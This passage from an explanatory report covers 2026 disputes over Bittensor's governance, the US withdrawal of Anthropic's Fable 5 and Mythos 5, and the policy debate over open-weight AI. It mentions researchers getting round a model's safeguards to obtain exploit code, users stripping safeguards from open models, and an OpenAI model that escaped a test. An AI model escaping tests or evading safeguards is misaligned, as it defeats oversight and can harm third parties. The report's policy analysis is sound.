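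|---|---|
| Steeves suspended payments of new TAO to Covenant AI's subnets | He had no power to do so. He had sold some of the subnets' tokens because the subnets were not running, and any holder's sale affects payments in the same way |
| He took away the team's control of its chat channels | He had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism |
| He shut down support for the team's subnets on his own | He was not sure what this meant |
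| He sold tokens publicly to put pressure on the team | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in it |

BTC-ECHO noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's accusations. Steeves's answer on payments fits the way Bittensor works, but it does not entirely clear him. If a subnet's income depends on how much TAO people put into it, a large investor can hurt a team by selling, without any special access to the software.

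Steeves did not answer the broader charge that he still controlled Bittensor through the Triumvirate. The public record supports part of that charge, because it shows that two key holders could change the rules without asking anyone. That is hard to reconcile with Bittensor's promise to prevent central control. It is unknown whether the key holders took orders from Steeves, since their names are secret.

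The price of TAO fell about 15% within two hours of the announcement. Covenant AI said it would continue its work elsewhere, and it could take its model along because the weights were public. Investors in its subnets could not leave so easily. In *Locked Stake & Conviction*, TAO Daily, a Bittensor news site sympathetic to the project, accused a subnet founder, evidently Dare, of selling subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO (about $10 million at that week's prices) before leaving.

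### Reforms since April 2026

Steeves, known online as Const, responded with a reform called conviction. Learn Bittensor's *Conviction* explains that investors can lock up a subnet's tokens for a period, and whoever has committed the most for the longest can become the subnet's owner. Previously, an owner could stop working and keep collecting the 18%. Steeves locked up his own holdings too, and TAO Daily reports that he can't withdraw them without a year's notice.

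Conviction may not replace many subnet owners. Manifold Labs, which runs a Bittensor subnet, points out in *Conviction Will Be Quiet* that a challenger has to buy 10% of the subnet's stake and lock it up in public for two months, which gives the owner plenty of time to respond. The reform addresses Steeves's complaint about Dare, but it leaves the Triumvirate's power untouched and so doesn't address Dare's complaint about Steeves.

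In June 2026 Steeves conceded much of Dare's broader point. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* summarises an essay in which he admitted that Bittensor was not decentralised in the way Bitcoin is, and that he and a few trusted engineers decided its direction. He argued that AI moves too fast for democratic decisions, and that giving up control too early would make the network's flaws permanent. He noted that Satoshi Nakamoto had also run Bitcoin for its first two and a half years. Steeves expected to give up control within about 18 months.

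His worry about permanent flaws is reasonable, given the argument over Bitcoin's block size. The comparison with Nakamoto is weaker, because Bittensor had been running for more than five years by then and investors had put far more money into it than anyone had put into Bitcoin under Nakamoto. Steeves also wrote that he would not listen to people who used decentralisation as a shield for their own profits. That may be true of some of his critics, but for now he decides which critics it applies to.

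Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes a system that Bittensor's developers have designed to replace the Triumvirate's unchecked power. A group of up to 20 people would make proposals, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve each one within seven days. A second body of at most 32 members, drawn from the leading subnet owners and the largest investors, would then have a day or two to object. A proposal would fail if 51% voted against it; otherwise it would take effect, even if nobody had voted for it.

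This would give people outside the foundation a veto again, though a weaker one than the Senate had, because it would work only if they were paying attention that day. Ordinary TAO holders would still have no vote, and the Triumvirate could still block any change by letting the seven days run out. Steeves promised in May that the new system would arrive in the summer of 2026, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. In August it was still in development, and control still rested with the two-of-three key.

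## The 2026 disputes over closed and open-weight AI models

Anthropic does not claim to be decentralised. It can change or withdraw its closed Claude models at any time, and the US government can try to make it do so. In June 2026 the government forced two models offline. A month later a Chinese company announced an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones, and debate shifted to models that nobody can withdraw once their weights are published.

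### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards against such uses. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that wanted to find and repair flaws.

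At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Bloomberg News (2026) obtained a copy and reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market.

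The order concerned foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Under US export law, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, as the law firm Steptoe explains. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer in San Francisco use Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

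Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a foreign military intelligence service. The department has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but no earlier letter had covered so many people.

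Both grounds were open to challenge. Export rules normally apply to something that leaves the country. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights of models like Fable 5 stay in the United States, and only access to them crosses the border. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. The military intelligence regulation covers particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country.

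### The stated reason and the evidence for it

Lutnick's letter gave little detail. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The immediate cause was a discovery that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on to officials. Researchers at the company had got round one of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify flaws in some software. In one case it also wrote code to demonstrate the flaw.

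Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone could download. If these tests are right, attackers could get everything in Amazon's report elsewhere despite the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it during the withdrawal.

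The government could still reasonably have worried that someone would next find a broader way round Fable 5's safeguards. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, such a method might have given the public much of what Anthropic had reserved for a few organisations. Anthropic admitted that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such methods, but said that no tester had yet found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

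Opinion on the order crossed party and professional lines. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, agreed with the Trump administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether open-weight models still on the market had the same abilities, what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted and who would decide.

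Some people also suspected that the order was revenge. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) observed that some people thought the government was singling Anthropic out, and that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat publicly. The order's secrecy made the suspicion hard to rebut, whether or not it was justified.

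### Customers and governments without access

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because competitors would move ahead while it waited. The order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the two models for dangers.

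Politicians abroad were alarmed by how dependent their countries were on American AI. Nolan (2026) collected their reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The order dominated discussion of AI at the G7 summit a few days later. Newsday (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American admission that advanced models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies would lose value if the US government could cut off their foreign customers, and promised more money for French companies.

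Europe would find it hard to replace American models. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Nolan, the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing power. On 3 June the European Commission had proposed tripling the European Union's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but had not settled how to pay for it. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggested that Europe develop smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match the largest American ones.

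Many countries that want "sovereign AI", meaning AI under their own control, start from somebody else's open-weight model. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* mentions Singapore's SEA-LION and the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think, which both use a version of Alibaba's Qwen, and argues that this merely exchanges one foreign dependence for another. That is only partly true. If Alibaba or the Chinese government objected, Singapore would lose future versions of Qwen but could keep using the weights it has downloaded, unlike Anthropic's customers, who lost the model they were already using.

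### How access returned

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 after deciding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. He removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 remained restricted to selected organisations.

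In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. It blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also rejects harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models, warn it quickly about serious ways round the safeguards and set aside computing power for the government's tests.

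Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the lack of a fair, transparent process set out in law. Arbitrum, the blockchain network with an elected emergency council, has written rules for freezing coins, whereas Anthropic's customers had no published rule for when the Commerce Department could cut off their access or what would restore it.

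The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6, which went only to a small group of partners on 26 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports both interventions. Fortune (2026) concluded that the United States was in effect licensing the most advanced models, although an executive order of 2 June had described cooperation with the government as voluntary.

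### The 2025 rule on model weights

An earlier American export rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models to any country, with a presumption of refusal outside a short list of allies. It did not cover published weights, because nobody can contain them once they are on the internet. The rule controlled the transfer of weights, so it would not by itself have stopped a foreign customer from using a model on an American server, which the order of June 2026 controlled directly.

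The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but as of July 2026 it had not formally removed the rule from the regulations. The Commerce Department could therefore resume enforcing it without issuing a new one.

Neither measure restricted open-weight models. As with the court ruling on Tornado Cash, the law favoured people who had given up control. Export controls applied to closed-model developers, who could still add safeguards and expel customers, but not to developers who had published their weights and could do neither. Few American companies would publish their best model just to escape an export rule, since they would be giving away their main product. But foreign customers had a new reason to prefer models that such controls could not restrict.

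### Kimi K3 and reports of a ban

Chinese developers soon took advantage of the withdrawal. Shares in Zhipu (Z.ai) rose more than 30% on 15 June after the company released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Zhipu wrote that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". The Information reported that developers who had built products on Fable 5 felt "burned" and were turning to open models.

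Price probably mattered at least as much as fear of another shutdown. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) lists the price of a million output tokens as $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 for Fable 5, about 14 times as much. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Nolan (2026) reported in August that Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. Many customers evidently found a cheaper model good enough, even when they stayed with Anthropic.

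On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. It was the first Chinese model to lead a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. This worried investors as well as officials. American companies were spending billions of dollars on data centres and expected to recover the money by charging for access to their models. If customers can download a similar model a few months later, these companies have less time to earn back the cost of each new model.

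Axios then reported that the government might restrict Chinese open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Officials could put Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issue security warnings, or make American companies that host the models meet security requirements and accept liability for them. The Commerce Department had reportedly drafted rules in the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation had blocked them. Kimi K3 and White House staff changes gave supporters of restrictions another chance.

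Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off" instead of formally banning Chinese models. He expected it to leave the big cloud companies willing to host the models, so that startups did not turn to less reputable hosts. A bank would understand such a hint and probably obey it. The fault in this method, as in Lutnick's letter, is that companies have no written rule to challenge.

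A real ban would be difficult to define. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* gives two examples of models whose status would be unclear: a Chinese model that an American company runs on its own servers, and one that an American startup improves and a European company then hosts. It also compares the proposals to past efforts against strong encryption and Bitcoin. Coin Center made a similar comparison to the Clipper chip.

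### The industry letter of 24 July

Startups objected first. On 22 July the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products, and argued that a ban would raise American startups' costs while their foreign competitors kept using the same models.

Two days later 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later, and the number of signatories eventually passed 150.

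The signers compared open-weight AI to open-source software, which grew from a movement against secret code into the foundation of much of the internet. Their economic case was that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own, and create competition among developers and among the cloud services that run the models. They added that customers can adapt an open-weight model and keep their data on their own machines, so no single supplier can lock them in.

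On safety, the letter's signers accept that developers lose control of weights after publishing them and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they point out that closed models can also fail, and that relying on a few of them means a single failure can affect many people. They want defenders to have models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also argue that a large community of researchers will find weaknesses that one company would miss, which is close to Eric Raymond's argument about bugs in open-source software.

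The signers asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also defended distillation as an ordinary technique. They wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models, rather than broad limits on distillation.

### Amodei's reply

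On 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply published by the company that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous abilities a "public good", because anyone can benefit from them for no more than the cost of running them.

Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks the release of weights is irrelevant to this, because the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese developer trained in secret and gave only to the army and the security services. He also fears that criminals will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will pursue harmful goals. He thinks open weights can make this danger worse, because developers can't monitor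 how released models are used or withdraw them. But barring American businesses from using these models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He proposed three measures. First, the United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop smugglers. Second, it should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. Third, all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. He thought China might agree to some cooperation on biological weapons, because they threaten China too.

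The letter and the reply overlap more than the public quarrel suggested:

| Subject | Nvidia and the other signers | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on open weights | Against | Against |
| Economic benefits | Wider access, more competition, more control for customers | Agrees, though he sees more competition only for some uses |
| Control after release | Developers lose it, which is a real risk | Agrees |
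| Safeguards | Open models make them easier to develop | The opposite seems at least as likely |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Broad access may help attackers more, especially in biology |
| Distillation | Normal technique; targeted remedies for unlawful uses | Targeted remedies, with strong action against industrial-scale copying |
| Tests before release | Rigorous testing, with protections based on demonstrated harm | Mandatory for every sufficiently capable model |
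| Computing power | More for American startups and researchers | No powerful chips for China |

Amodei and the signers disagree most deeply over whether attackers or defenders gain more from access to a dangerous ability. In software, a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw and repair it. Amodei gives a less encouraging example from biology, where a capable model might help someone produce a dangerous virus quickly, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, even in an emergency. The signers argue mostly from software and so don't address this problem. Amodei presents the biological danger as a worry and wants tests to show how large it is.

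If a closed model fails a mandatory test, its developer can add a classifier or restrict access to certain customers and try again. An open-weight developer can add safeguards too, but users can remove them. The same test could therefore keep the most capable open-weight models off the market while closed models with the same abilities passed. That might be the right result for a model that would help someone cause a pandemic, but it would still amount to a ban on some open-weight models. Amodei and the signers therefore disagree more than their shared opposition to a general ban implies.

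### Who would profit

Nvidia sells chips for running open-weight models, so it gains if many companies run their own models instead of renting them from a few developers. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the big signers had a business interest in open models. Microsoft and Google sell access to them, and many supporters wanted to weaken Anthropic and OpenAI. The Linux Foundation had less to gain financially, but it hosts open-source projects and has good reason to defend the open-source tradition.

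Anthropic and OpenAI had the opposite interest, because cheap open models put pressure on their prices. The New York Times reported that both were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. A company can oppose a ban on all open-weight models and still want limits on Chinese ones, so the reported lobbying does not strictly contradict Amodei's statement. But it is a reason to examine Anthropic's lobbying as well as its public statements.

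The measures Amodei proposes would also help his company. Limits on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Mandatory tests would cost Anthropic some money, but it already has staff for this work, and a small developer of a very capable model might not. Profiting from an argument doesn't make either side wrong, but each side's claims about what is safest should be tested independently.

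### Private use by dissidents

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, which supports activists under authoritarian governments, values open weights for a different reason. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) describes a dissident who needs AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses a closed model, the company receives everything she types. A government can demand the records, or a spy or rogue employee can steal them. An open-weight model running on her own computer sends nothing to anyone. Closed models also usually require a bank card, which excludes many people in the countries where he works.

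The argument about dissidents' privacy is stronger than the general one about competition, because a dissident may go to prison if her messages leak. Anthropic decided to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study misuse and stop attackers, but those records would endanger a dissident whose government obtained them.

Gladstein accepts that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak to power the assistants activists need. Larger models need expensive hardware, and activists who rent it must trust a cloud company with their messages. Open weights still give them a wider choice of companies, including some outside their government's reach.

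He goes too far when he writes that nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face. A government can block the site, and the site's owner can remove a model, as GitHub did with the xz code, although nobody can take the weights back from people who already have copies. By Gladstein's account, Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, so the leading chip designer now owns an important means of distributing open models.

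Authoritarian governments can download the same models, and Gladstein says that China already uses AI for surveillance and censorship on an unprecedented scale. At least for surveillance, though, closing the weights would hurt activists more than the Chinese government. China would still have AI from its own developers, but many activists would lose AI they can use privately.

### The Hugging Face break-in

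Supporters of open models often cite the break-in at Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and Hugging Face's investigators turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help. The Atlantic Council concluded that the danger did not depend on whether a model was open or closed, or American or Chinese.

Anthropic's description of Fable 5 helps to explain such refusals. A request to analyse an attack may look the same whether it comes from the attacker or the victim. Anthropic therefore set its classifiers to block ambiguous requests, along with some that were probably harmless. Blocking more requests makes it harder for attackers to get help from the model, but it also turns away more defenders.

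A closed-model developer can avoid this by giving a less restricted version to defenders it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. That would have helped Hugging Face only if the company had been approved before the attack. Approved defenders can also lose access, as they did along with everybody else when Mythos 5 was withdrawn in June. A security team that normally uses a closed model can keep a weaker open-weight one on its own machines as a backup.

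### GLM-5.3 and the loss of recall

In late July, The Decoder reported that the newest Chinese models, including Kimi K3, trailed far behind Western ones on hacking tests. But in September, Anthropic reported that Zhipu's new open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could build complete working attacks on software by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

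The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China highlighted this result in a joint report in November, without naming Anthropic. They added that NIST, the government's standards agency, considered Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks, and that a user could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Because NIST, unlike Anthropic, does not compete with Zhipu, its assessment makes the finding harder to dismiss.

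A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer impose new safeguards on everyone who uses it, as the responses to Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 show. When Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic retrained its classifier and applied the change to every user at once. Anthropic could also look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. Zhipu can improve its own hosted service and its next release, but people who have downloaded GLM-5.3's weights can ignore both.

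The joint report also describes attacks on South Korean banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October. According to press reports the committees cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China with a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that open models have already helped criminals, though it does not show how much damage the attacker could have done without an open model. A company running a closed model might have noticed the activity and cut the attacker off.

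### What Kimi K3.1 Pro's developers removed

Developers can try to make a model less dangerous before they publish it. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November, having removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Users can remove a model's trained refusals more easily than they can add knowledge it never acquired.

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that the removal of hacking skills lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the removal took away about a sixth of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained.

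The likely explanation is that hacking relies largely on ordinary programming skill. A model that can repair a complicated program also has much of the skill needed to break it. Someone with the weights could also train the model further on the missing material. Removing dangerous data may work better in biology, where fewer everyday tasks require the same knowledge, but Moonshot's test does not cover biology.

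The result is still useful because it shows that a commercial developer was willing to give up some ability for safety and to say how much. In July, Amodei mentioned another possibility, which was research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts. He called it promising but did not claim that it had solved the problem.

### How far open models lag behind

If open models are always some months behind closed ones, the public has that long to prepare for each new danger. Estimates of the delay vary with the test and the models:

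| Date in 2026 | Source | Open-weight model or ability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI, a US government testing centre | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| October | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Sebastian Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

The first two figures come from the National Law Review. Epoch AI's estimate is from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka calculated the December figure from general benchmark scores. The same calculation put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

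The figures suggest that the general gap narrowed during 2026, but the testers used different methods, so the figures don't form a single trend. The gap in hacking ability was still longer than the general gap. Both gaps compare open models with publicly available closed ones, so they leave out unreleased models.

Three to seven months is not much time for defence, given how slowly organisations dealt with the Log4j flaw and how few of the flaws Anthropic reported had been fixed by June 2026. The delay most helps large organisations that get early access to closed models and have staff to act on what they find. A small hospital may benefit little.

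### US policy in December 2026

The United States has not banned open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that on 4 August White House officials told the leading American developers that open-weight models would not have to be tested under the government's new framework. The framework was voluntary anyway, and officials had no easy way to make a Chinese developer submit a model. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. The decision was a setback for Amodei, who had asked for mandatory tests of both closed and open-weight models.

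The government has been more willing to act on how Chinese companies build their models. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining advanced Nvidia chips. In September three security agencies warned about Chinese developers. House investigators say federal inquiries found major developers using fake accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the outputs of American models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had not put any developer on its trade blacklist over distillation or announced a comprehensive policy on the practice. Zhipu was already on that list, yet Americans could still download its models. Anthropic had changed its service to make large-scale copying harder.

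In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, because a developer needs them before it has any weights to publish. But if the accusation against Moonshot is true, chip controls can be evaded too.

The House committees' report of 20 November calls for tighter limits on Chinese AI models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the chairs want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. They fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone equipment. Huawei's products were so common in rural networks by the time Washington acted that Congress had to create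 a $5 billion programme to replace them. An AI model may be harder to trace, since anyone can modify it, rename it and build it into another product.

The chairs also warn that the terms of Chinese models are changing. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Redis made a similar change to its database licence, but its users could keep the last open version. A company that relies on an old AI model is in a weaker position than those users, because rivals may overtake it within months and a group that forked the model would need a lot of computing power to keep up.

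The committees' recommendations do not bind American companies. Congress has not passed any of the main bills on advanced AI, as Transformer reported on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. An American business may therefore still download and use a Chinese open-weight model in most circumstances, although a federal contractor or a bank has reason to expect restrictions. American developers of the most capable closed models have less certainty. They are supposed to cooperate voluntarily with government reviews, but since June 2026 they have known that the Commerce Department may order them to cut off their customers the same day.

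## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

People on both sides of the 2026 disputes argued from precedent. Nvidia and its co-signers compared open-weight models to open-source software, and Coin Center compared limits on them to the Clipper chip. A precedent is a good guide only if the two cases share the features that decided the outcome. Open-weight models share some of these features with the older technologies but not others:

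| | Encryption software | Open-source code | Blockchains | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone withdraw a release? | No | No, though a registry can stop supplying it | Only if enough operators agree to change the ledger or its rules | No, though hosting sites can stop supplying it |
| Can anyone fix a flaw for every user? | No, users have to update | No, but most users want the fix | Yes, if enough operators install it | No, and some users will refuse the fix |
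| Does inspection reveal faults? | Often, if experts look | Often, if experts look | Often, because code and transactions are public | Testing reveals some, but nobody can read the weights |
| What does an independent successor cost? | At first, one programmer's time | Wages for a team | Little to copy, but users and miners are hard to win over | Millions to billions of dollars, and scarce chips |
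| Who bears the harm? | Mostly the user, sometimes victims of crimes it hides | Users, and people whose data they hold | Mostly people who own coins | Often people who never used the model |
| Where are the chokepoints? | Few after release | Names, registries, code-hosting sites | Stablecoin issuers, exchanges, large mining pools | Chips, electricity and cloud services, and to a lesser extent hosting sites |

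The technologies differ least in whether they can be withdrawn after release. Nobody could recall PGP once it had left the United States, so open-weight models are not the first technology that can't be recalled. Blockchains are the easiest of the four to reverse because their operators have to keep agreeing on a single record.

The comparison holds only partly for inspection. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models are easier to evaluate than closed ones because anyone can scrutinise them. This is true of testing, because researchers who have the weights can run experiments that a closed model's safety filters would block, and the developer can't retire the model halfway through the work. But Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that weights alone are not enough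 for every check. For example, a model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data, and outsiders can't easily find out unless the developer describes or publishes that data.

The differences over fixes, victims and the cost of a successor matter more, because they determine what people can do after something goes wrong.

### A flaw in a library and a dangerous ability in a model

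Suppose one researcher finds a flaw in a software library that thousands of companies use, and another finds that an open-weight model published six months ago can plan attacks on the control systems of water plants. Both report their findings on the same day.

| Step | Flaw in the library | Dangerous ability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | The researcher tells the maintainers privately. Attackers can't use the flaw unless they find it too. | The researcher tells the developer privately. Anyone with a copy can already use the ability if they think to ask for it. |
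| 2. Repair | The maintainers write a patch, usually within days or weeks. OpenSSL took six days over Heartbleed and Log4j took 16 over Log4Shell. | The developer trains a safer version, probably over some weeks. Existing copies do not change. |
| 3. Distribution | Registries and Linux distributions can supply the patch within hours. | Hosting sites can delete the old version within hours, and cloud companies can stop offering it. Private copies remain. |
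| 4. Adoption | Big companies may install the patch within a day. Others take weeks, and a few never do it. | Honest users may switch to the safer version. Attackers keep the old one. |
| 5. Remaining danger | A patched system is safe from this flaw. | Water companies have to secure every plant, which could take years. |

The two cases differ most clearly at step 4. Companies that use the library are the likely victims of the flaw, so they have a good reason to install the patch. But Seger and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a safety update to a model usually removes an ability. People who want that ability, whether for crime or for something as harmless as nude art, have a reason to refuse the update.

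At step 5, the weaknesses are in the water plants, so the model's developer has nothing left to repair. The developer of a closed model could at least block the requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

AI models can now turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within hours, so the library's maintainers have less time than they used to, and the delay between steps 3 and 4 is more dangerous than it was at the time of Heartbleed. The water companies could also use the model in this example to find their own weaknesses before an attacker did. The main question in the research on publication is whether such help makes up for the danger.

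### When publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research gives more help to people who want to misuse it or to people trying to stop them. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer security term for keeping a flaw private until the developers have fixed it.

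OpenAI's critics also used arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that an attacker could easily do the same. One of them objected to OpenAI's delay of several months because software researchers often wait only about a month.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had drawn the comparison too readily. In their account, publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It helps defenders more if it brings in more people to work on a defence, and if a good defence exists and is easy to spread. People gain most if they have enough skill to apply a discovery but not enough to make it themselves. Published weights also help people who couldn't afford to train a model.

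Software flaws score well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Locks score badly. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had broken the Clipper chip, showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering scores worst, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

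Shevlane and Dafoe placed AI closer to locks than to software. Criminals had recently used a computer-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Programs that detect AI output offered only partial help, because attackers can train their models to avoid detection and checking every phone call would amount to mass surveillance. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant share of cases, and would do so more often than publishing computer security research.

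That conclusion was based on AI in 2020, which could mainly imitate people. By 2026 AI models were also finding flaws in software, the field where disclosure had worked best. Defenders can use these models too, but maintainers already get more reports than they can handle. The balance between attackers and defenders in software now depends less on whether a fix is possible than on whether enough people have time to write and install it.

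Seger and colleagues applied the same tests to highly capable models in 2023. They too concluded, with reservations, that publishing such models favours attackers more than publishing software does. One reason was that users could easily remove safeguards. For example, anyone could switch off the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code.

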